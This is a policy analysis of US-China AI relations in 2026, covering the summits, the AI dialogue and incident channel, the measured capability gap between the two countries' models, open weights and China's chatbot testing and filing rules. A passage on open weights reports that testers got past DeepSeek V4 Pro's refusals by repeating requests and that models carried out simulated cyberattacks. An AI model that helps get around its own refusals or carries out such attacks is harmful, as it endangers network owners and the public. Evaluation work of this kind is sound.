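# The United States and China in Advanced AI: What Each Could Learn and What a Workable Relationship Needs

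## The two governments, the technology and what they have agreed so far

Companies in the United States and China build most of the world's strongest artificial intelligence (AI) models, and both governments treat the technology as a source of economic and military power. Each government also restricts what the other country can buy. The United States limits sales of advanced chips, and China controls exports of certain minerals that chipmakers need. Since 2024 the two governments have also talked about AI's dangers. In 2026 President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping met three times, in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen. They set up a dialogue on AI and agreed to open a line for warning each other of serious AI incidents. A fourth meeting is due in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

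Each government's account of the Washington summit has only three sentences on the dialogue and the warning line, and the two accounts use different names for the technology.

### Transformative AI

Transformative AI is AI whose effects on the economy, science and military power would be comparable to those of the industrial revolution. The definition depends only on these effects, so a system could meet it whatever its design or test scores, even if it did not resemble a human mind. Researchers disagree about how close today's frontier models (general-purpose systems at or near the highest capability reached so far) come to meeting it. Politicians have nonetheless begun to describe AI in similar terms. Interfax-Ukraine reported that at the November summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) in Shenzhen, Trump called the technology the biggest transformation since the industrial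 revolution.

Trump dislikes the phrase "artificial intelligence" and says "super intelligence", or SI, instead. Researchers use "superintelligence" to mean a system far more capable than the best human minds, but Trump means AI in general, so an American document on "SI incidents" covers ordinary AI too.

Earlier technology contests between great powers were narrower. Governments built nuclear weapons in state laboratories, and a rival could count missiles from orbit and detect test explosions with seismographs. The space race had a visible finish. The dispute over fifth-generation mobile networks concerned one industry. Transformative AI would affect growth, science and defence together, and private companies are building it. A finished model is a file of numbers that anyone who obtains it can copy at almost no cost. AI also already does part of the work of AI research. A government that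 expects the resulting gains to compound has a reason to fear falling behind that did not apply to mobile networks.

The technology also gives the rivals a reason to talk. A model that escapes its developer's control, or helps a terrorist make a weapon, could do damage in both countries, whichever of them built it. Each government therefore has some interest in the other's competence, even while it hopes to stay ahead.

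### Who decides in Washington

Trump and the White House set American policy. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, speaks for the administration on AI, while the National Security Council coordinates the security agencies. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, a Bloomberg report, describes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as the lead American official on China, and he also negotiates with Beijing about AI.

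The Commerce Department has legal authority over chip exports and houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the government. Commerce issued the rule of 16 November that tightened Chinese access to advanced chips, but according to Mint, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote it. The week before, Bessent had criticized Commerce because its trade blacklist omitted a company with ties to a businesswoman whom the US government is investigating over possible chip smuggling. He later played down the differences, telling CNBC that everyone was committed to following the president's instructions.

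So the same man is offering China a dialogue and tightening the restrictions it most resents. That could help, since He Lifeng, his Chinese counterpart, is at least talking to someone involved in both. It could also mean that whoever handles the safety talks has to handle every chip dispute too.

The models come from private laboratories, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. These companies choose what to train and mostly decide when to release it. Their executives and those of their suppliers also attend the summits. *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026) listed Sam Altman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang, then head of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Tim Cook of Apple as likely guests at the September state dinner. Neither government's text gives the companies a role in the dialogue.

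### Who decides in Beijing

In China, the Communist Party leadership under Xi sets policy and the State Council, the country's cabinet, carries it out. Vice Premier He Lifeng leads the economic talks with the United States and now the AI talks. The Ministry of Commerce runs China's export controls and briefs the press on what the negotiators have done. Foreign Minister Wang Yi publicly explains what the leaders' agreements are supposed to mean.

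The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of public AI services, has day-to-day authority over AI products. It is also the office of a Party commission that Xi chairs. The CAC runs the filing system, under which a provider submits a model or algorithm with a safety assessment before or at public release.

The main Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Moonshot AI and Zhipu. Huawei is the best-known Chinese maker of AI chips. Most are private companies, as in the United States. Several publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The Chinese state has more direct control over these companies than the US government has over OpenAI. Chinese regulators can delay a chatbot's release, but they do not necessarily know what a laboratory is training.

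### From Geneva to Beijing

The two governments held their first talks devoted to AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. President Joe Biden and Xi had agreed to hold them in California the previous November. Officials from the National Security Council and the State Department met a Chinese delegation led by the Foreign Ministry. In separate accounts afterwards, the Americans said they had raised Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese said they had objected to American technology restrictions. The two delegations announced no joint result. No second round followed under Biden, but he and Xi affirmed in Lima that November that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

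Two years later Trump made the first visit to Beijing by an American president since 2017. The White House announced in *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) that the two leaders would build a relationship of "strategic stability on the basis of fairness and reciprocity". The Congressional Research Service (2026) noted that the Chinese accounts did not include the words about fairness and reciprocity.

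Trump and Xi discussed AI guardrails at the Beijing summit, Stan reported, but signed no agreement on AI. Relations were tense before they met. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reports that Washington had sanctioned Chinese satellite-imagery firms and oil refineries, and that Kratsios had written a memo accusing Chinese entities of stealing frontier AI from American companies on an "industrial scale".

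### New York and Washington, September 2026

The talks that did produce something were part of a trade negotiation. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that He Lifeng met Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer in New York on Sunday 20 September for the eighth round of economic consultations, and that the agenda included AI. Four days later the Ministry of Commerce described this as the two countries' first AI dialogue "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", in the wording of Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The two governments had already held AI talks in Geneva. The September session was the first in a new format led by He and Bessent, according to CCTV News' *中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*.

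The change of format raised the level of the talks from officials below cabinet rank in Geneva to a vice premier and a treasury secretary in New York. No one from CAISI or the CAC, the two bodies that examine models, appears in the published accounts. The format also ties the AI talks to the trade calendar. The current trade truce lasts until 10 January 2027, and if it collapses, the AI dialogue loses the mechanism through which it is held.

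Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the official Chinese list of outcomes, with AI seventh of the eight. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthrough from the summit as a whole, though analysts told the network that the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

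### The two September texts

ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) printed the AI passages of the White House fact sheet and the State Council's English version together. The passages correspond almost clause by clause, so the differences are easy to see.

| | White House fact sheet | State Council version |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
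| Status of the talks | the two countries "established" them | the two sides agree on their "establishment" |
| Subject | risks and benefits related to SI | risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Warning line | a bilateral channel for "SI incidents" | a bilateral channel for "AI incidents" |

The conspicuous difference is in what the two governments call the technology. The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", but the Chinese list uses "AI" throughout. According to CNA's *China, US agree to AI dialogue, tariff cuts on $30 billion*, the Chinese Foreign Ministry said in a separate statement only that Beijing valued Washington's use of the new term. That is a courtesy that doesn't commit China to anything, and it is hard to read as the adoption the White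 House described.

The other differences are slight, and translation could explain some of them. "By November", unlike "in November", would allow an earlier meeting. The omissions common to both texts matter more. Neither defines an incident or limits what anyone may build. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear what kind of notification each side would give the other.

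A less noticed difference is in the political formula around the AI passage. The Chinese accounts left out "fairness and reciprocity" in May. In September, the Chinese list included both words and put "respect" before them. Wang Yi then gave his interpretation in *Visit Chalks Out Path to More Stability*, which ran in a China Watch supplement to the Los Angeles Times rather than in the paper's news pages. He said respect covers each country's social system and core interests, and fairness includes not seeking "unilateral absolute advantage".

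That is hard to reconcile with what Trump told reporters the day after Xi's visit ended. He said that China wanted to "stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot" and that he intended to keep the lead. He said he had had a "big talk" with Xi on the subject, then a moment later that they had not spent much time on it. Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) quotes Kratsios as saying that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

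### What each side wanted from the November round

Chinese and American officials have since given only partly overlapping descriptions of the next exchange. The fullest Chinese version is unofficial and comes from Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster. Its *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* cited a person close to the Chinese negotiating team, who said that time had been short in September, so the two countries planned to get to specific questions in November. For those talks, the account proposed that the governments agree on how to classify and grade AI risks, since they could hardly coordinate on "major risks" without a shared idea of what one is. It also proposed that they settle which incidents to report and how fast, and that they place AI governance in a wider framework where more countries have a voice.

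Bessent gave the American version on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), which drew on his prepared remarks, he expected the Shenzhen summit to advance the dialogue, which was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command. He said competition would continue and Americans should "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the countries. He wanted a relationship based on "balance and reciprocity", leaving out the word "respect", which Beijing had put first.

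Both versions include incident warnings. Bessent's testing exchange and Yuyuan Tantian's grading of risks could complement each other, because testers need to agree on which results are alarming. But the call for a wider framework is close to what Kratsios had already ruled out.

### Shenzhen, 19 November

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for about an hour on the sidelines of the APEC summit, three days after the new chip rule. In a show of warmth, Xi greeted Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any other foreign leader since taking power in 2012 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Trump told him that there would never be a problem as long as the two of them were in charge. Good relations may indeed depend on the two leaders, which is not entirely reassuring because Trump had two years left in office and his party had just lost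 ground in the midterm elections.

The summit produced less of substance. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, the Chinese readout promised an action plan for "strategic stability" and more cooperation on AI and drug control. Global Times (2026), drawing on Xinhua, reported that Xi called for the two countries to communicate and coordinate more on AI safety risks and to ensure that AI always remains under human control. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions, which he counted among the trip's main achievements.

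BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) went further, reporting that the two leaders had agreed on minimum guardrails for AI safety. That claim should not count as an outcome of the summit. The phrase does not appear in the Chinese readout as Global Times and The Straits Times relayed it, and the American side had not yet published its own readout when The Straits Times reported. Bessent did not use the phrase either in his CNBC remarks, as reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The closest support is a remark by Trump, which Mint relayed from Fox News, that he and Xi both want regulations. That does not mean they agreed on a minimum, and BigGo's report adds that they did not go into what superintelligence means.

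Trump's speech to the APEC leaders makes an agreed set of rules even less likely. He acknowledged that the technology has some bad elements and urged care in managing them, Interfax-Ukraine reported. But he opposed globalist regulation in any form and anything else that might control or restrain SI, and promised that the United States would not allow it. A bilateral warning line is compatible with that position, but much of what Chinese officials mean by AI governance probably is not. Whether Xi's demand for human control is compatible depends on whether it remains a principle that each government applies at home or becomes something that one government checks in the other's laboratories.

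### The round announced for 27 November

In both official texts from September, the two governments promised another exchange by the end of November. The Taiwanese newspaper UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the two sides had confirmed 27 November and were preparing the agenda and the list of participants within the trade mechanism. That report is the only source for the date, and its details call for some caution because it gives the original deadline as the fourth quarter rather than the end of November. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an essay by Gilad Abiri on what the dialogue should take up next, was published on 24 November with a caption that still described the round as scheduled for that month.

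As of 4 December, there is no known public report that the round took place. The negotiators may have met without announcing it, or they may have postponed the round until closer to the Miami summit. If they did not meet, the two governments missed the only deadline on AI that they set in September.

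## How each country builds and spreads AI, and how far apart they are

Trump said in September that the United States was leading China in AI "by a lot". In early October an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence put the difference between the best American and Chinese models at 3 per cent, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). Both statements have some evidence behind them. People measure the gap in test scores, months, chips or customers, and these measures give different results partly because the two countries have built their industries differently.

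### Closed models and open weights

In the United States, a handful of laboratories raise large sums from investors and technology companies, train frontier models and keep the weights secret. Customers use the models online and pay by subscription or by use. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, as Caixin Global (2026) summarized it, put American private investment in AI at $285.9 billion and counted 50 notable American models against 30 Chinese ones. Comparing private investment alone overstates the American lead, because state-backed funds in China provide some of the funding that venture capital would otherwise provide.

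Chinese internet groups such as Alibaba and ByteDance fund their models from their other businesses, and start-ups such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI compete with them. Most of these companies publish the weights of their best models. Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, has done so the longest. Its GLM series began at Tsinghua University, where researchers published the first weights in March 2021, according to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026).

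Publishing a model makes commercial sense for a company that is short of chips, because other firms supply the hardware and the model reaches users its developer could not have served. But it is a poor way to earn money. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. Bloomberg Intelligence analyst Robert Lea counted more than 1,100 large language models on the Chinese market and thought the price war among their developers could keep the industry unprofitable until 2030.

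The split between the countries is partial. OpenAI published an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, in August 2025, and a month later Alibaba offered Qwen3-Max only through a paid interface.

### Chips, electricity and people

The United States has its largest advantage in compute, with roughly 16 times as much as China according to 80,000 Hours. This figure is best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate, because nobody outside the companies can count the chips that Chinese developers rent abroad or buy on the black market.

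China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. In 2024 it added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity, against roughly 50 in the United States. Most of China's new capacity was solar and wind, which on average produce well below their rated capacity, so the gap in added output is smaller. China's state-owned grid companies also build long-distance lines from the interior to the coast, and since 2022 the government has steered data centres towards inland provinces where power is cheap.

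Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organization GovAI, doubts in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that this electricity will decide much. She points out that industry takes almost two-thirds of China's electricity, that the country has less of it per person than the United States, and that no amount of power makes up for missing chips and memory. Cheap electricity does let Chinese operators run less efficient chips, but extra power helps most in a country with advanced chips not yet plugged in, and at present that is the United States.

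The two countries' talent pools overlap. 80,000 Hours reports that more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degree in China, and that many of them then moved to America. Qian cites research showing that people of Chinese origin made up 35.7 per cent of the top AI researchers in the United States in 2025. Of 100 such researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. Well-known returnees, such as Moonshot's chief executive Yang Zhilin, are therefore exceptions in that group. But people who had settled in America by 2019 are a poor guide to what this year's graduates will do, and 80,000 Hours reports that more of China's researchers now stay in China.

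Those who stay in China accept lower pay, roughly an eighth of American pay by Qian's estimate, and have less compute for testing ideas. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff. Its small staff is a handicap but also makes its results more impressive.

Qian argues that laboratories in both countries train on largely the same, mostly Western, internet, which casts doubt on the common assumption that China's size and surveillance system give it an advantage in data. Only about 1.1 per cent of web content is in Chinese, and platforms such as WeChat shut out other companies' crawlers. Developers also now spend more of their effort on post-training, the stage in which they refine a model with specialized examples and practice tasks. The research firm SemiAnalysis, cited by Qian, estimated that post-training took about 5 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined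 compute in early 2024 and would take 55 per cent by late 2026. China's suppliers of these examples and tasks are at a much earlier stage than America's.

### AI Plus

The Chinese government puts much of its effort into getting people and firms to use AI. In August 2025 the State Council issued the AI Plus plan, which calls for the use of AI in science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. It sets targets for the "penetration rate" of smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user) of above 70 per cent by 2027 and above 90 per cent by 2030. Ministries and provinces then write their own versions of the plan. Many cities hand out vouchers that lower the cost of renting compute, and state-owned companies face pressure to find uses for AI.

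The plan doesn't depend on frontier models, because a steelworks that checks its plate for cracks with a camera and a modest model helps to meet the target. Cheap open-weight models suit the plan well. In one set of security tests by the British government, DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost $0.28 per task, while Anthropic's Opus 4.5, a model of similar skill, cost $12.50. Part of that difference arises because Opus 4.5 is an expensive American model. When CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model of similar overall ability, the Chinese model ranged from 53 per cent cheaper to 41 per cent more expensive, depending on the test.

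The targets are weak evidence of how widely Chinese firms use AI. "Penetration" can be defined loosely, and officials whose careers depend on reaching a percentage will usually report that they reached it. Qian complains that Americans often mistake the ambitions in Chinese policy documents for achievements.

### How far behind are the Chinese models?

Three organizations publish most of the careful measurements. Epoch AI, a research group, combines the results of dozens of tests into its Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch sets the scale by assigning 130 points to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) and 150 to OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025). Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a version of the index that covers only computer security. CAISI evaluates individual Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI, 2026) and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 (*Assessment of Z.ai's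 GLM-5.2*, 2026). Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) compared both models with closed ones in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026).

| Measured by | Models | Field | Lag behind the leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese models since 2023, data to December 2025 | General | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | General | About 8 months |
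| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | General | About 6 months (level with GPT-5.2) |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Cyber | About 4 months (level with Opus 4.6) |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

CAISI adapted its scoring from the statistics of school examinations. It assigns each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The model's chance of solving the task is p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)), so a model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI fits these values to all the results at once, giving equal weight to each of five fields, and scales them so that every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released the same month, scored 1,260, so its odds of solving a given task are about 14 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek's model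 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

The measured gap depends heavily on the choice of tests. On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro was only about two months behind. It beat Opus 4.6 on all three of CAISI's mathematics competitions, which are public and on which every strong model now gets almost full marks. But on PortBench, a programming test that CAISI keeps private, V4 Pro scored 44 per cent and Opus 4.6 scored 60 per cent. On a mostly unpublished set of abstract puzzles, they scored 46 and 63 per cent. Models may do better on well-known tests because developers tune for them or because the answers leak into the training data.

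CAISI is hardly neutral, since Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models, but it committed to its list of tests before it saw the results. Artificial Analysis, a private company, found the same pattern. In October it rebuilt its index to give more weight to practical tasks and 60 per cent of the weight to tests with private questions or hidden answers. According to ITHome's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026), the gap between the leader and the best open model then grew from 3 points to 12. The 12-point figure counts Kimi K3.1 Pro as open, although Moonshot hadn't yet published its weights. The best models with downloadable weights were 26 points behind the leader.

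Lea's 3 per cent gap deserves little weight. It compares scores of 81.1 and 83.4 on LiveBench, a public ranking, and a few points near the top of a test can hide a large difference in ability. The same caution applies to the 2.7 per cent gap in the Stanford index. But a Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, led every other model on one of the nine tests in the new Artificial Analysis index.

It is less clear whether the gap is closing. UK AISI found open-weight models 6 to 10 months behind on cyber tasks through most of 2025, so its later estimate of 4 to 7 months does show the gap narrowing. But it warned that this result might not hold after the jump in ability it saw that April in GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview. In July, UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested Moonshot's newest model, Kimi K3 (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*,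 2026). Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2, but it never gained full control in 41 attempts to turn a known browser flaw into a working attack. The best American models did so 20 times on average.

By November some reporters were describing a widening gap. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, in Tom's Hardware, suggests that it could reach nine months as chip restrictions and defences against distillation take effect. This forecast relies partly on treating Epoch's cyber result as a measure of general ability. On the evidence so far, Chinese models are about half a year behind, give or take a few months. They probably gained ground until mid-2026 and may have lost some since.

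The leading Chinese developer keeps changing. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was the best Chinese model when CAISI (2025) tested it in November 2025. DeepSeek had taken the lead by April, Z.ai by June and Moonshot again by July. An American policy that held back only one of these companies would probably not hold back China for long.

### Turning points into months

Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by about 14 index points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason step by step. A lag in points then converts into a lag in months:

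months behind = 12 × (points behind) ÷ (points gained per year)

A model 7 points behind is 12 × 7 ÷ 14, or six months, behind.

The calculation is simple, but scores rise in jumps as companies release new models. The pseudonymous blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, describes three ways to handle this: measuring the lag from the frontier model just above the follower's score, from the one just below, or from a smooth line through all the leaders. For DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025 with 144.6 points, the three methods give similar answers. OpenAI's o3 had passed that score about seven and a half months earlier, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had come just short of it about eight months earlier, and the 14-point trend also gives eight months.

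It matters more for the open-weight models of early 2026. Epoch AI estimated that they were 8 points behind the closed frontier on average, and four months behind. At 14 points a year, gaining 8 points would take nearly seven months. The most likely explanation is that the frontier had just jumped, so an open model could match the leaders' models from four months earlier and still trail their newest release by a wide margin.

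The gap also widens and narrows as new models come out. Alibaba's best Qwen3 model of July 2025 scored 145.3, about 2 points below xAI's Grok 4 from the same month. In December, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored about the same as the Alibaba model, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 154. China could therefore have appeared to have almost caught up in July but to be falling behind in December. Epoch's margin of error for the Alibaba model alone ran from 141.9 to 148.4, a range equal to more than five months of progress at the usual rate.

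The same lag in months is also a larger gap in ability when progress speeds up. If the frontier began to rise by 28 points a year on Epoch's index and China stayed six months behind, the gap would grow from 7 points to 14, which is more than half the distance between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Models that don't reason step by step have improved by only about 6 points a year, and at that speed a six-month lag would be 3 points.

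Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, put the American lead at six to nine months. His figure fits the measurements, but how much the lead matters also depends on how fast the leaders will advance.

### Why the chip gap is so much larger

China trails the United States by no more than half a year, despite having one-sixteenth of the compute. Epoch's estimates of training compute, which it marks as speculative for the American models, help explain why the gap isn't larger. GPT-5 took about 16 times as much compute to train as Kimi K2 Thinking, which came out three months later and scored 5 points lower. Grok 4 took more than 100 times as much as the Kimi model and scored only about 2 points higher. Each further gain in ability takes a multiple of the compute, and a company that trains later can use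 more efficient methods that others have already worked out. Distillation and rented American chips also help Chinese developers, though how much is disputed.

The compute advantage matters more once a model is finished. A company with 16 times the chips can serve many more customers and run more experiments and AI agents. Comparing only the best models shows little of this. If AI systems take over more of the research, the number of copies each country can run could matter more than which country has the slightly better model.

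Adoption depends on things that neither measure covers, such as price, trust and how well a firm keeps its records. The United States leads in number of users. 80,000 Hours reports that ByteDance's chatbot has about 380 million users a month, while ChatGPT has more than twice as many in a week. China leads in industrial robots, according to the Stanford index. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, reported in September 2025 that use of Chinese open-weight models was rising fast worldwide, even though DeepSeek's models trailed on performance and security. Developers' user figures don't include people who run downloaded copies, so they miss part of the Chinese total.

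### The dispute over open weights

UK AISI points out that an organization can run a downloaded model on its own machines without sending data to the developer. It can also adapt the model to its own work, and nobody can later change the model or take it away. Scientists can study the weights directly, and some of UK AISI's safety research relies on that.

The case against open weights is that nobody can undo a release. A company that runs a closed model can watch for misuse, block an account, repair a safeguard or withdraw the model. It loses these options when it publishes the weights, and users can remove a model's trained refusals fairly easily. They may not even need to, because the refusals have gaps. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests in CAISI's tests, but it never refused any of ten tasks that involved building a working software attack. UK AISI got past DeepSeek V4 Pro's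 refusals by asking again. Kimi K3 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one of ten tries. The simulated network had no active defenders, but some real networks are not much better protected.

Much of the disagreement over open models is about what defenders can do before an open model matches a closed one. UK AISI puts this gap at four to seven months and treats it as time for people with access to the strongest closed models to prepare. That may be enough for a software company to find and fix its worst flaws. It is far too short to prepare for a new pathogen, and in CAISI's tests GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models did. The case for openness is therefore much stronger for coding and translation than for biology. Testing models for a few dangerous abilities before publishing them would preserve most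 of the benefits of openness.

Companies in both countries also have a commercial stake in the dispute. American laboratories that sell access to closed models would gain from limits on free competitors, and Chinese developers depend on open release to reach foreign customers. But neither government can confine the consequences of open release to its own country, because once a model's weights are online, criminals in either country can download them.

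### What the United States could borrow

Americans have the chips, so building power infrastructure faster would probably help them more than it helps China. American data centre developers often wait years for a grid connection. Chinese planners build transmission lines before customers arrive, and American regulators could allow more of this along routes where demand is nearly certain.

China builds quickly partly because of state ownership and because officials can override local opposition. American regulators can't remove that opposition, and perhaps shouldn't. American households might also have to pay for power lines to data centres that never open. Regulators could reduce that risk by making data-centre companies pay for the capacity they reserve, whether or not they use it.

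China's attention to ordinary firms is the other practice worth copying. American AI companies sell mainly to customers who already know what they want. A small manufacturer may need someone to visit, look at its records and tell it honestly whether AI would help. American states have long done something similar for farmers through agricultural extension services. The objection is that officials are bad at choosing technologies and that a national campaign would produce many useless pilot projects. China's percentage targets encourage such projects, so an American version should leave out the targets and offer advice that firms can refuse.

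### What China could borrow

American investors finance companies that may lose money for years, and accept that most will fail. The managers of Chinese state funds have to answer for losses of public money, which makes them cautious. More private investors willing to wait for returns would help Chinese laboratories whose ideas look odd at first. DeepSeek, for example, grew out of a hedge fund whose founder was willing to pay for research.

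However, the best-known Chinese laboratories may not be short of money. CAISI noted that Z.ai listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 at a value of $7 billion and was worth $65 billion by mid-July, on 2025 revenue of $105 million. Its mid-July value was about 600 times that revenue. Still, investors' money cannot buy chips that the United States refuses to sell, and it can inflate a bubble.

China could also try harder to attract foreign researchers. In October 2025 it introduced the K visa, which lets young scientists and engineers come without a job offer. Many Chinese objected online that the country's own graduates were struggling to find work. The visa also doesn't change the salaries and scarce compute that Qian describes, or the censored internet. China would probably have more success recruiting its own researchers from abroad, particularly if the United States makes them feel unwelcome.

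Room for independent research would be the hardest thing for China to adopt. It already produces 41 per cent of the top AI papers by Stanford's count, but its academics lack the security to publish that a nationally favoured company's model is dangerous, or that a government programme has failed. The Party would object that institutions it doesn't supervise can become centres of political opposition, and it has acted on that fear for decades. It might accept a narrower freedom to test models and publish their faults, since an unreported fault would hurt Chinese users first.

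## How China regulates AI models, and what the United States could take from it

Instead of a general AI law, China has binding rules for particular kinds of service, technical standards that turn those rules into tests, and advisory documents about dangers the rules don't yet cover. The binding rules mostly govern what chatbots may tell the public, while the advisory documents also discuss AI that escapes human control. An American who reads only the rules will mistake the whole system for censorship, while one who reads only the advisory documents will greatly overestimate how tightly China restricts dangerous models.

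### Training data and tests

A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public has to prepare for the tests in *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China that took effect in November 2025. The industry helped write the tests for its own products. DeepSeek, Baidu and the cloud divisions of Alibaba and Huawei worked on the draft, along with universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

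The company starts by checking a random sample of training data from each source, such as a website or a purchased dataset. It may not use the source if more than 5 per cent of the sample contains "illegal and unhealthy information". It repeats the check after collecting the data and then filters all of it. Assessors review at least 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images, and at least 96 per cent must be clean. In an automated check of at least a tenth of the data, at least 98 per cent must be clean. The company must also record where its data came from and get people's consent before training on their personal information.

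The company then tests the model itself. It writes banks of questions, draws random samples and counts the results.

| What the company tests | Smallest question bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether answers are safe | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90 per cent safe |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95 per cent |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | Refuses at most 5 per cent |

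A safe answer shows none of 31 types of risk. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", which range from inciting people to overthrow the socialist system to promoting terrorism and pornography. Nine concern discrimination, five commercial wrongs such as copyright infringement, and seven individual rights such as privacy. The last two are inaccurate answers and useless ones in sensitive services such as medicine. The company has to update its questions every month and a separate list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords every week.

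The questions that a model should answer cover subjects including China's political system, its history and its "heroic martyrs", so a company can't pass by training its chatbot to refuse everything political. The chatbot has to give acceptable answers. The 90 per cent mark also applies to the model's raw output, before any website filter removes an answer. This may be one reason why Chinese open-weight models avoid some political subjects even when someone runs them on a laptop in the United States.

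The pass mark for safe answers is more lenient than it looks. A bank of 2,000 questions needs only 50 on any one type of discrimination or political offence, so a sample of 1,000 would contain about 25 of them. A model that failed all 25 would lose 2.5 percentage points and could still pass comfortably. The test also doesn't measure how the risk of an unsafe answer grows when a user repeats a question. If a model answered a question unsafely one time in ten, a user who asked it ten times would have about a 65 per cent chance of getting at least one unsafe answer (1 − 0.9¹⁰). These weaknesses may be tolerable for rude or biased answers, but they would make the test a poor way to check whether a model would help someone with a biological weapon.

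### Filing, labels and supervision

Once its test results are ready, the company files its algorithm with the central CAC and its generative AI service with the provincial office, as Yin, Deng and colleagues, lawyers at the Chinese firm Fangda Partners, explain in *Cybersecurity 2026*. Both procedures apply to services that can shape public opinion or mobilize people, which in practice includes most public chatbots. According to Digital Policy Alert, a company whose product only calls a model that someone else has already filed has the lighter duty of registering with the local office. Either way, the company must show users the model's name and its filing or registration number.

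The number of filed services grew from 346 at the end of March 2025 (China Daily, *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China*, 2025) to 748 by the end of that year (MLex, *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025*, 2026). By 30 June 2026 it had reached 988, with another 598 registered applications. The June 2026 figures come from the CAC and are reported in *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, a guide by AppInChina, a company that helps foreign firms enter the Chinese market.

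Once the chatbot is running, the company has to label the chatbot's output. Rules in force since 1 September 2025 require a visible label, such as a line stating that AI generated the content, and a hidden one in the file's metadata. The standard also requires the company to watch for attacks on the model, suspend users who keep entering forbidden material, and reassess the model after an important update.

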